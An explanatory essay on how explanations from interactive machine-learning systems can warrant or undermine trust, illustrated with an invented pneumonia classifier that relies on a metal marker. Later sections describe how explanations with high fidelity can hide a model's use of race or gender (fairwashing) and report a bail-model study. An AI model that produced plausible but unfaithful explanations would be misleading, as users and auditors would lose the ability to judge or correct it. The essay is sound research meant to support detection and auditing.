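# Explanations and justified trust in interactive machine learning, for people and AI agents

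## What are explanations and trust in a system where person and model take turns?

In interactive machine learning, a person reviews and corrects a predictive model's outputs while it is still learning, and the model changes after each correction. Many of these systems attach an explanation to each output, meaning information offered as the reason for it, such as highlighted words, a rule or a written argument. The person can then accept the output, correct it, or explain to the system why it is wrong. Designers add explanations largely in the hope of giving people good reason to trust the model. Whether the model deserves trust is a separate question from whether its explanations do, because a good model can come with misleading explanations and a bad model with accurate ones.

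### The loop, and who starts it

In an ordinary machine-learning project, subject experts rarely work on the model directly. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes machine-learning specialists who sorted protein structures into clusters for biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists would object that two proteins belonged in different clusters, or that a cluster was too small. The specialists would then adjust the parameters and bring a new clustering to the next meeting. Interactive machine learning fits many such cycles into a single sitting. The model predicts, an interface shows the prediction, the person responds, and the model retrains on the response. *Power to the People* describes these updates as rapid (the model changes at once), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (the change is small), so that someone with no training in machine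 learning can steer the model by trial and error.

An early example is Crayons, the 2003 system with which Fails and Olsen introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction research. A user brushes over parts of a picture to mark them as foreground or background, the system classifies every pixel, and the user brushes again wherever the result looks wrong. The person can change too. A professional cellist who was training a program to recognise her bowing gestures learned from its outputs that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

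In Crayons, the user picks which cases get feedback. In active learning, an algorithm picks them, typically the unlabelled examples on which the model is least certain, and asks the person to label each one. This tends to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, but it limits the person to answering questions. When Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot this way, participants found the stream of questions annoying, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) raises a problem more directly related to trust, which is that plain active learning doesn't show people what the model has learned or how their answers changed it. The paper credits EluciDebug, a program that sorted e-mail, with first adding explanations to the interaction. EluciDebug showed which words drove each decision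 and let the user raise or lower a word's importance.

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can start an exchange, ask, correct or propose. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) worked out when the machine should do so, using LookOut, an e-mail assistant that could open the calendar and draft an appointment, as the test case. A user could call up LookOut with a click. Otherwise, it estimated from the text of a message the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something, and depending on $p$ it waited, asked, or went ahead. The choice between acting and waiting depends on which has the higher expected utility. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an unwanted interruption has a loss of 1 and a failure to offer wanted help has a loss of 4. Acting is then better than waiting when $4p > 1 - p$, or $p > 0.2$. *Mixed-Initiative Context*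 (2026) recounts how interactive machine learning later took up the idea, along with the demand that people be able to read and correct what the machine contributes.

### An invented X-ray classifier

In an invented case, a classifier takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. It was trained on films from two hospitals. One treats far more pneumonia than the other, and its technicians happen to place a metal marker in the corner of the image. The marker therefore goes with the disease in the training films, and the classifier has partly learned to rely on it. It also responds, correctly, to cloudy areas in the lungs. A radiologist sees each film with a probability and an explanation, and confirms or corrects the system's output. Either side can start an exchange, because the radiologist can call up any film and the system can flag one when its prediction is uncertain. The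 classifier does well on new films from the two hospitals, but it would miss cases at a third hospital where nobody uses the marker.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. A network trained on the pool scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861.

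Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital a film came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of films from the two main sites, and heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token in the corner. They did not establish that the pneumonia network used the token, which it hardly needed because most regions of a film were enough to identify the hospital. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs that a newer model, trained on both images and medical reports, also relied on shortcuts, which are cues that go with a disease in the data without being part of it. In one dataset they could not tell whether the cue was scanner noise or an "R" marker in the corner.

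### What the radiologist might see

The simplest kind of explanation highlights parts of the input. On the invented film, colour would cover the marked corner and, more faintly, a cloudy patch in the left lung. For text, the same method highlights words. Other systems show training cases that resemble the present one, or weigh concepts a person would recognise, such as "enlarged heart".

A highlight has to come from some calculation, and the best-known one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME builds a local stand-in, a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For an image it works like this:

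1. Cut the film into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original film.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present, and allow only a few patches to count.

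In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the film, $z$ an altered copy, and $z'$ the list of ones and zeros that records which patches the copy keeps. LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The squared term penalises disagreement with the classifier. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and original grows, at a rate that $\sigma$ sets. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity; in practice it rules out any model that uses more than $K$ patches. Solving this exactly is too slow, so LIME first selects $K$ patches with the Lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, and then fits their weights by least squares.

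Suppose the classifier outputs 0.90 for the intact film, 0.50 with the corner greyed out, 0.65 with the cloudy lung patch greyed out, and 0.25 with both greyed out, while greying out a shoulder changes nothing. The stand-in then outputs 0.25, plus 0.40 if the corner is visible, plus 0.25 if the lung patch is visible. The radiologist sees the corner highlighted more strongly than the lung patch, which is a fair account of what this classifier does with this film.

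The effects of patches seldom add up so neatly in a real classifier. Fidelity is how often a stand-in gives the same output as the model it imitates, and LIME is fitted for it only near the one input. If the classifier behaves very irregularly even there, no short linear formula will match it. Patches also can't explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", although the sepia isn't in any particular patch. A classifier that recognised a hospital by faint scanner noise across the whole film would be just as hard to catch this way. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also showed that the fitting itself adds uncertainty, because the copies are random.

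LIME is a post-hoc method, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the output, without reading it from the model's workings. A rule can also be post-hoc, but sometimes it is part of the model. An accurate rule for the invented classifier would have to mention the marker. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a case from a Covid-19 study in which neural networks scored an X-ray for several clinical features and a decision tree turned the scores into a diagnosis. The explanation put the path through the tree into words. It said the diagnosis was not Covid because the probability of air-space opacification (cloudiness in the lung) was low, the probability of an enlarged heart was high, and so on. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation left out an opacification in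 the right upper lobe, which was consistent with Covid.

A written rationale is an argument in ordinary prose, and a language model can write one for nearly anything. For the invented film, it might read, "There is an opacity in the left lower lobe with blurred margins, which suggests pneumonia." A reasoning trace looks similar, but the model writes it before its final answer. The trace might go over each lung in turn and consider heart failure before settling on pneumonia. Because it comes first, it can affect the answer, which a post-hoc rationale cannot, though it may not have done so in a given case.

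Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The sentence about the left lower lobe is plausible but largely unfaithful, because the marker influenced the output more. The highlight on the corner is faithful, though absurd as a medical reason. Most radiologists would probably prefer the sentence, so someone who rates explanations by whether they sound like good radiology will choose the less faithful one.

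### Where the hope came from

The demand that people be able to understand learning machines is decades old. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) listed intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, beyond more accurate, cheaper or faster information. In 1988 Michie used this aim to define three grades of learner. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner must teach it to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

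*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) gave practical reasons for explanations. It reported that clients of expert systems, the advisory programs of the day, wanted explanations as well as answers. Michie and Hayes-Michie also thought it dangerous to automate work like air-traffic control with knowledge that people could not read. They tested their methods on a chess endgame with about a hundred million positions. It was so hard that only three of the thirteen grandmasters they asked to comment on one winning line replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private.

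Nobody tested the ultra-strong grade with people for thirty years. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues found that participants could not work out a relational concept from examples but could apply the definition that a program had learned from those examples. But in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai (2020) found that people given a machine-learned theory too demanding for human readers played simple games worse than people who had learned unaided.

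Michie's test measures what the person can do afterwards, which is not quite the same as whether they have reason to trust the machine. A trainee who learned the rule "marker in the corner, so pneumonia" would score better on films from the two invented hospitals but would be a worse doctor.

The LIME paper explicitly linked explanations to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues worried that people would not use a model they did not trust, and noted that explanations had made people more willing to accept film recommendations. They also wanted explanations to expose bad models, which sometimes means lowering trust instead of raising it. To test this, they deliberately trained a classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had some training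 in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world. After they saw LIME's highlights, three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

So the explanations lowered trust, and rightly. But the study didn't include a good model, so we can't tell from it whether the same highlights would also have lowered trust in a model that deserved it. The students also reported only an opinion. Trust is an attitude of believing that a model will do what is expected of it and accepting the risk that it will not, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Ribeiro and colleagues combine the two when they define trusting a prediction as trusting it enough to act on it. A radiologist who doubts the classifier but signs off on its outputs because she is forty films behind relies on it without much trust. A colleague may think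 highly of it and still read every film first. Their trust is justified only if the classifier's actual trustworthiness causes it.

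## When is trust in a model justified, and what can an explanation add?

The idea that trust is justified only if a model's trustworthiness causes it comes from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), which tried to define what researchers mean when they say that explanations build trust. The paper calls justified trust "warranted", and its account of it also involves a risk and a contract.

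### Risk, a contract and a cause

Jacovi and colleagues start from a sociological definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust therefore requires risk, meaning that the person must regard some outcome as bad, and as possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model takes such a risk, because an applicant with a good score may still default. A radiologist who looks at a classifier's output only after making up her mind about a film takes almost no such risk, so her agreement with it isn't trust. For the same reason, asking people in an experiment whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

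People also trust a model to do something in particular, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. The contract might be to classify accurately, to keep data private or to treat two groups alike, and it includes the conditions in which the model will be used. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract, so we can't say whether a model is trustworthy without specifying the contract. The invented X-ray classifier is trustworthy to the contract "detect pneumonia on films from these two hospitals" but not to "detect pneumonia on films from any hospital".

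Whether trust is warranted also depends on what causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. The trust may well turn out to be correct, since companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models. Even then, the trust is unwarranted and the user has been lucky, because if someone quietly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much. Trust that came from the model's performance would fall, and researchers can test for this difference in an experiment.

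Two older standards are easier to meet by luck. Sociologists count trust between people as justified if nobody betrayed it, and automation researchers call trust calibrated if its level matches what the system can do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust.

The causal definition is too weak in one respect. It requires only that some change in the model's capability would change the person's trust, so a radiologist who would notice nothing until the classifier got every film wrong still meets it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that a causal link doesn't determine how much trust is right. They imagine a physician who stops checking a system's outputs because it now displays summary statistics of its training data.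 Even if the statistics are a real sign of quality, they don't justify stopping all checks.

### Reasons and track records

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways in which trustworthiness can cause trust. Trust is intrinsic when it comes from seeing how the model reaches its outputs. An explanation produces intrinsic trust only if the reader understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the reader's existing expectations of good reasoning. A layperson can follow a small decision tree for diagnosis, but can't tell whether it is a good one without knowing what a diagnosis should depend on. These expectations can be modest, such as that the number of commas in a text shouldn't affect how a model classifies it.

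The philosophy of action has a distinction that helps separate these two requirements, and *Justifiability and AI* applies it to algorithms. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. The metal marker is, loosely speaking, the classifier's motivating reason for a high output, but it isn't a normative reason for anyone to believe that the patient has pneumonia.

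A fluent written rationale can seem to meet both requirements while failing the first. Suppose a language model would write the same sentence about the left lower lobe whether the classifier had used the lung or the marker. Trust based on that sentence would depend no more on what the classifier used than trust based on a polished interface would.

Trust is extrinsic when it comes from what the model does. Trust in a doctor is extrinsic when it rests on a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a demanding school, rather than on the respectable studies the doctor cites. For a model, the evidence can be experts' opinions, results in actual use, or results on a test set. Jacovi and colleagues say that extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation. For that trust to be justified, the test cases must have correct labels and resemble the cases the person will face, conditions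 must not have drifted much since the test, and the score must measure whether the model fulfills the contract in question. A test on new films from the two invented hospitals meets these demands for the narrow contract but not for the broad one. The difference in performance can be large, as Zech and colleagues found when they tested a real network they had trained on films from Indiana.

### An explanation that should lower trust

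Suppose the radiologist has seen the classifier's good test results and plans to use it at a third hospital, where she is about to move. She then sees an explanation for one film that mostly highlights the corner. She understands that the classifier is relying on the metal marker there, and she knows that markers don't cause pneumonia. She should now trust the classifier less at the third hospital, but not much less at the two old ones, because the tests covered those. She does now know, though, that its performance at the old hospitals depends on technicians continuing to use the marker.

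Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should increase trust in a model that deserves it, increase distrust in a model that doesn't, or make the model itself more trustworthy, in each case with respect to a stated contract. This revises the common claim that explanations exist to increase trust.

An explanation, such as highlighted pixels, doesn't change the classifier, but it could make the model more trustworthy by showing when its outputs are likely to be right. One published example is a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but is more accurate on some kinds of case than on others. With made-up numbers, suppose it classifies 90 of 100 films of adults correctly but only 10 of 100 films of children. If an explanation revealed this pattern, a reader could accept the outputs for adults, reverse those for children, and be right on 180 of the 200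 films.

### Testing instead of explaining

Running the model on enough films of adults and children would also reveal the pattern. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that, in general, the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability, the ability to see how the model makes its decisions, is neither.

Shen accepts that trust concerns contracts, and defines a contract so that running the model can settle whether the model keeps it. A contract consists of the data that the model will face, some tasks that measure its behaviour on those data, and a rule for what counts as success. How trustworthy a model $f$ seems is then a probability,

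$$P\bigl(S(f)=1 \mid B\bigr)$$

where $S(f)=1$ means that the model succeeds on the contract, and $B$ is the available evidence about its behaviour. Someone who can run $f$ on any data and any task can collect the evidence that matters without looking inside. Interpretability isn't enough by itself, Shen argues, because for anything complicated people rightly want trials as well as theory. Programmers test code that they have already read. And people do trust black boxes: doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

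Some philosophers argue something similar. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) presents computational reliabilism as an alternative to making algorithms transparent. On this view, people can justifiably believe an opaque algorithm's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, defends trust in AI that nobody can explain, as long as the trust has a sound inductive basis. Fan replied that such systems do not qualify as objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

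The best reply to Shen is that being able to run a model doesn't provide films to test it on, or the right answers for them. The radiologist has no labelled films from the third hospital until she gets there. Shen grants that interpretability has advantages in such cases: it needs less data, copes with contracts that nobody has fully spelled out, and is especially good at revealing failures. One of Shen's examples is a network that recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the picture. Anyone who knows this can predict that the network will have trouble with pictures of sauce without a spoon.

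The line between running a model and explaining it is also not very sharp. LIME only runs the classifier on altered copies of a film, so it uses the access that Shen considers sufficient, and it adds a suggestion about what to test.

The claim that interaction is necessary is weaker still. Shen allows that people can judge a simple model on a simple contract by reading it. In another of Shen's examples, heart patients come to trust a pacemaker by checking their own pulse, although they can't run the device at will.

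Interactive learning poses another problem for Shen's argument, which treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. A model that retrains after each correction becomes a new function each time, so earlier test results describe a previous version of the model. Someone could rerun the tests after every update. If no one does, an explanation of the latest output is at least about the current model.

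So justified trust doesn't strictly require an explanation, and the two requirements for intrinsic trust imply that an explanation isn't sufficient either. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) quote those requirements in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* and add that even in the best case, explainability doesn't show that using a model is justifiable. Explanations are most useful for cases that the tests don't cover.

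### When explanations run out of time

It then matters how often people can get an explanation that works for them. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) are pessimistic about this. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, they model explanation as a search. The explainer knows $N$ concepts, all linked to one another, and the listener shares $K$ of them. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a shared concept and build a path from it. The explainer can't see which concepts are shared and tries them one at a time, so the expected number of attempts is

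$$E(T)=\frac{N}{K+1}$$

With 300 concepts, this comes to 10 attempts if the listener shares 29 of them, and 100 attempts if the listener shares two.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two sides have little in common. If the explainer initially considers every amount of overlap equally likely, the first attempt has a one-in-two chance of success. If it fails, the second has only about a one-in-three chance. If the time spent on each attempt is worth 40% as much as a successful explanation, it is rational to give up after one failure, even if the two sides do share a concept that could have been found.

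People may be unable to understand a useful output even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly, as Truong and colleagues assume. They must then either reject the output or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute for understanding, because someone who accepts a result without understanding it can't adapt it or pass it on properly. They also worry that people will trust language models because of explanations that are compelling but spurious.

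Truong and colleagues' result shows that people will sometimes have to accept outputs without an explanation, but not that they would be justified in doing so. They would need extrinsic trust to be justified, and Truong and colleagues themselves recommend that AI systems build verifiable track records in particular fields. Their model also describes a demanding kind of explanation, which ties a new idea to what the listener already knows. A radiologist doesn't need to understand neural networks to see that the corner of a film shouldn't matter. An explainer who knows something about the audience also wouldn't pick concepts blindly.

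### The doctor, the patient and the classifier

Ferrario and Loi have a more basic objection about who is trusting what. They define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. On this definition, explanations foster a physician's trust in a model only if they give her good reason to believe it is reliable and she justifiably checks it less because of that belief.

They doubt that explanations do either. Tests, rather than explanations, show that a model is reliable, and an explainable model that has had few tests doesn't deserve more trust than an opaque one that has succeeded on many more and more varied cases. Developers may use explanations to find bugs, but they still need to test the repaired model to show that it is reliable. A physician who studies highlights to decide whether an output is an error is monitoring the model, which on this definition is the opposite of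 trusting it.

Ferrario and Loi give the example of a dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier about a skin lesion. The classifier is more accurate on average than physicians with the same experience, so overruling it without further evidence would be rash. The dermatologist calls up a highlight of the pixels that mattered most, sees that they lie far from the lesion, and keeps to the original diagnosis. The explanation makes the dermatologist and classifier more reliable together, even though the classifier itself has not improved, so it can support the patient's trust in the pair. Ferrario and Loi describe the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it trusts the users of AI not to trust AI completely. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, also connects warranted trust with the people who receive a decision, and says that the people who make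 it gain autonomy.

Jacovi and colleagues hold that an explanation can make the model itself more trustworthy. Ferrario and Loi disagree, and they seem to be right. In the example with adults and children, the model is still right on half of the films, but a reader with the explanation is right on 90%.

Their claim about the physician is less convincing. They measure a reduction in monitoring against what the physician would do without an explanation. If she can tell from a glance at the highlight which films need a full second reading, she may spend less effort overall and still catch as many errors. She would then trust the classifier more, by their own definition. The reduction in monitoring would be justified only if an experiment had shown that the highlights pick out the errors.

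### Ropes, hands and hospitals

Some philosophers think that the physician can't trust the classifier, however good it is. Giubilini repeats an example from Richard Holton, in which a climber can take either a rope or a companion's hand. The two may be equally reliable, but only the companion could betray the climber.

Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. They can have confidence in AI, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, which would be enough if trust were only a rational prediction. But Ryan holds that trust also requires that the other party could act from goodwill or bear responsibility for a commitment, and that AI can do neither. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that the missing element is responsiveness to other people's trust, which institutions and even animals can have. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust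 Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* gives the example of a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust, which by that standard couldn't be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care.

Jacovi and colleagues prefer "trust" to "reliance" because people attribute intentions to AI. They exclude trust in developers because they consider it trust between people. Ryan thinks that treating a machine as if it could be trustworthy is misplaced trust.

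The disagreement is partly about a word, since Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intentions. Their requirement that trust be caused by the model's capability makes just as much sense if we replace "trust" with "willingness to rely". Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue similarly in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that communicating how reliable a system is suffices for calibration, and that morally trustworthy AI is unnecessary. *Caveat usor* (2023) finds "trust enthusiasts" and "trust sceptics" each partly right. Ferrario (2025) called it "somewhat disheartening" that the argument was still going on at the end of 2025.

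The sceptics have a point about responsibility that doesn't depend on the word "trust". If the classifier misses a pneumonia because a film has no marker, nobody can sensibly blame the classifier. Ryan warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) argues that the social and technical setting around a system should earn trust, not just the system itself. An explanation of the classifier's output for one film can't show whether the developers tested the classifier elsewhere, or whether anyone will act on a radiologist's complaint.

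### Decisions without an answer key

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions don't fit the assumption behind most of the arguments so far, that an output is either right or wrong. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. It recommends the left one because it is shorter, which is true. But the left path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was accurate and the hiker trusted it, but knowing this does little to show whether the decision was good. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

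Benk and Sokol accept that matching trust to trustworthiness makes sense in a "small world", where people know the options, the possible outcomes and their own goals. In a "large world", nobody knows all of these, and goals can change while people are deciding, sometimes under the AI's influence. For large worlds, Benk and Sokol would rather have people and AI tools work out together what is uncertain and what the decision is about, a process their title calls two-way alignment. They argue that focusing on trust hinders this process by reducing the decision to accepting or rejecting one recommendation.

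A defender of Jacovi and colleagues can answer that the contract already partly addresses this problem. The hiker had grounds to trust the tool to find the shorter path, but not the safer one. Anyone who had spelled out the contract would have noticed that it didn't cover safety, and a hiker who read the explanation "because it is shorter" might have noticed too. An explanation can thus help people discover what they want from a model.

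But no contract can settle whether the hiker should go on at all, and a doctor with an excellent pneumonia detector may still have to decide whether a frail patient would want treatment. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied trust calibration to decisions it doesn't suit, not that trust is irrelevant. This seems right, and the causal account of trust works best for outputs that someone could in principle check.

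### From an explanation to justified trust

For such outputs, an explanation can give a person justified trust in a model under these conditions:

1. There is a stated contract, and the person stands to lose something if the model breaks it.
2. The explanation is faithful in the respects that matter to the contract. If it would look the same whatever the model did, it can't connect the person's trust to the model.
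3. The person understands the explanation and knows enough about the subject to tell good reasons from bad ones.
4. There is evidence that a model with these reasons succeeds on the cases that the contract covers. A sensible highlight on one film says little about the next thousand, so this will usually take tests.
5. The explanation and the tests concern the current model, not a version from before the last round of corrections.
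6. The person's trust rises and falls with what the explanation and the tests show, and by a fitting amount.

Justified distrust takes much less evidence than justified trust. The radiologist can tell from a single faithful highlight that a film with the same lungs but no marker would probably score much lower. That is enough reason not to rely on the classifier at the third hospital until someone has tested it there.

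## How can a model and its explanation differ in trustworthiness?

The radiologist's distrust of the classifier was justified because the highlight on the corner was faithful, but she could not have known that from the highlight alone. A faulty explanation method could have highlighted the same corner for a classifier that ignores the marker, and she would then have rejected a good model.

### Four combinations

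Suppose there are two classifiers, a flawed one that relies on the metal marker and a sound one that responds only to the lungs and does about as well at a third hospital as at the first two. Either can come with a faithful or an unfaithful highlight, and the radiologist believes whatever highlight she sees.

| Model | Explanation | What the highlight covers | What she may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
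| Sound | Faithful | The cloudy lung patch | That this output must be right |
| Sound | Unfaithful | The corner | That the classifier relies on the marker and will fail elsewhere |
| Flawed | Faithful | The corner | That this patient doesn't have pneumonia |
| Flawed | Unfaithful | The cloudy lung patch | That the classifier reads lungs and will work elsewhere |

Even with a faithful highlight, she can get a diagnosis wrong. The sound classifier can use the right patch and still mistake heart failure for pneumonia. The flawed one is right about most films from the two old hospitals, so when the highlight is on the corner, she should read the film herself instead of reversing the output. Each of these mistakes affects one patient, but an unfaithful highlight leads her to misjudge the classifier, which affects every later patient.

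She can't tell from a highlighted lung patch whether the classifier is sound or flawed, because both can come with one.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between whether a language model's answer is correct and whether its explanation of that answer is accurate. A model can give a wrong answer and accurately report how it got there, or it can give a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced the answer. They worry more about the second case because people often find such explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

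### What makes an explanation misleading

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, turned this into a definition. Let $B$ be the model and $E$ an explanation of it, in their case a simpler stand-in model that people can read. Let $O(E)$ be 1 if a person who has seen $E$ trusts $B$, and 0 if not. Let $O^*(B)$ be 1 if $B$ really is trustworthy, and 0 if not. The explanation is misleading when

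$$O(E) \neq O^*(B)$$

Both unfaithful highlights in the table are misleading by this definition, including the one that leads the radiologist to distrust a good classifier. But "misleading" and "unfaithful" don't mean the same thing. If an unfaithful highlight covered the patient's shoulder, the radiologist would distrust the flawed classifier and be correct by luck, though cropping the shoulders out of every film would not fix it. A faithful highlight on the corner could also mislead a reader who saw no harm in relying on markers.

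Lakkaraju and Bastani find $O^*(B)$ by showing people the model itself and asking whether they trust it. The standard is therefore whether someone who could see how the model works would trust it. This requires readers who know what to look for and a model simple enough to read, which a neural network for X-rays is not.

### Why high fidelity doesn't prevent it

A stand-in with high fidelity can still mislead people, because fidelity compares only outputs, and two models can reach the same outputs from different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as $1 - L(E,B)$, where $L(E,B)$ is the rate at which the stand-in and the model disagree on cases drawn from the data.

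Their proof uses an example in which every case has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal. People think a model ought to use $x_1$ and must not use $x_2$. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_2 \geq 0$, and the explanation outputs 1 whenever $x_1 \geq 0$. The two outputs always match, so the explanation has perfect fidelity, even though it contains only the permitted feature and the model uses only the forbidden one.

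The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Take a cruder version of the flawed classifier, which outputs "pneumonia" exactly when it detects a marker, and a stand-in rule, "if a lung is cloudy, then pneumonia". With made-up numbers for 1,000 films from the two old hospitals:

| Films | Number | Classifier's output | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, cloudy lung | 380 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
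| Marker, clear lungs | 20 | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| No marker, cloudy lung | 15 | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| No marker, clear lungs | 585 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia |

The two agree on 965 films, so the rule has a fidelity of 96.5%. The rule is also medically sound, so the radiologist who reads it will think the classifier relies on the lungs. The third hospital has 200 films, of which 80 show a cloudy lung and none has a marker. The rule outputs "pneumonia" for 80 films and the classifier for none. Fidelity falls to 60%, and if those 80 patients have pneumonia, the classifier misses all of them.

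Fidelity is an average, and here it hides the 35 films that have either the marker or cloudiness but not both. The rule disagrees with the classifier on every one of them. Someone who looked for such films, or painted the marker out of a few, would quickly discover the problem. But if the marker and cloudiness always appeared together, no test on realistic films could reveal which one the classifier used.

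Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general condition. Suppose that people accept an explanation that contains the features they want, leaves out the ones they object to, and disagrees with the model at a rate of at most $\epsilon_+$. Then a misleading explanation of an untrustworthy model exists whenever

$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \leq \epsilon_+$$

Here $E$ is the best readable explanation with no restriction on features. $\epsilon_R$ is the rate of disagreement between $B$ and the best model that respects people's wishes about features. $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost when a readable explanation of that model must respect the same wishes. If each of the three quantities is 0.01, the left side is 0.04, so people who tolerate 5% disagreement can be misled. In practice, $\epsilon_R$ is small when the forbidden features can be inferred from the others, as race often can from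 a postal code.

A dishonest company could exploit this, a practice researchers call fairwashing. As *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes, many stand-ins can have similar fidelity but differ in how fair they look, so a developer can optimise for both fidelity and apparent fairness. An auditor can compare fidelity between subgroups and treat a large gap as suspicious, but any imperfect stand-in will have some gap.

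Discrimination can also be hidden by changing the model instead of the explanation method. LIME and similar methods rely on altered copies of a case, many of which don't resemble any real data. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, describe models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on unrealistic ones, so the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination. Their check, which uses only real data, caught this manipulation every time they tried it. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that audits can still be useful, but that no post-hoc method is guaranteed to distinguish every fair model from every unfair one.

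### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations fool people who know the subject. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how American judges decide on bail, and showed them the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 released defendants. The students marked which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, and which it should leave out. The clearest choices were to leave out race and gender and to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

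Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using a set of if-then rules that relied on race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It predicted 83% of unseen cases correctly. They also built three explanations of the model, with nearly equal fidelity. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

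| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted features, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

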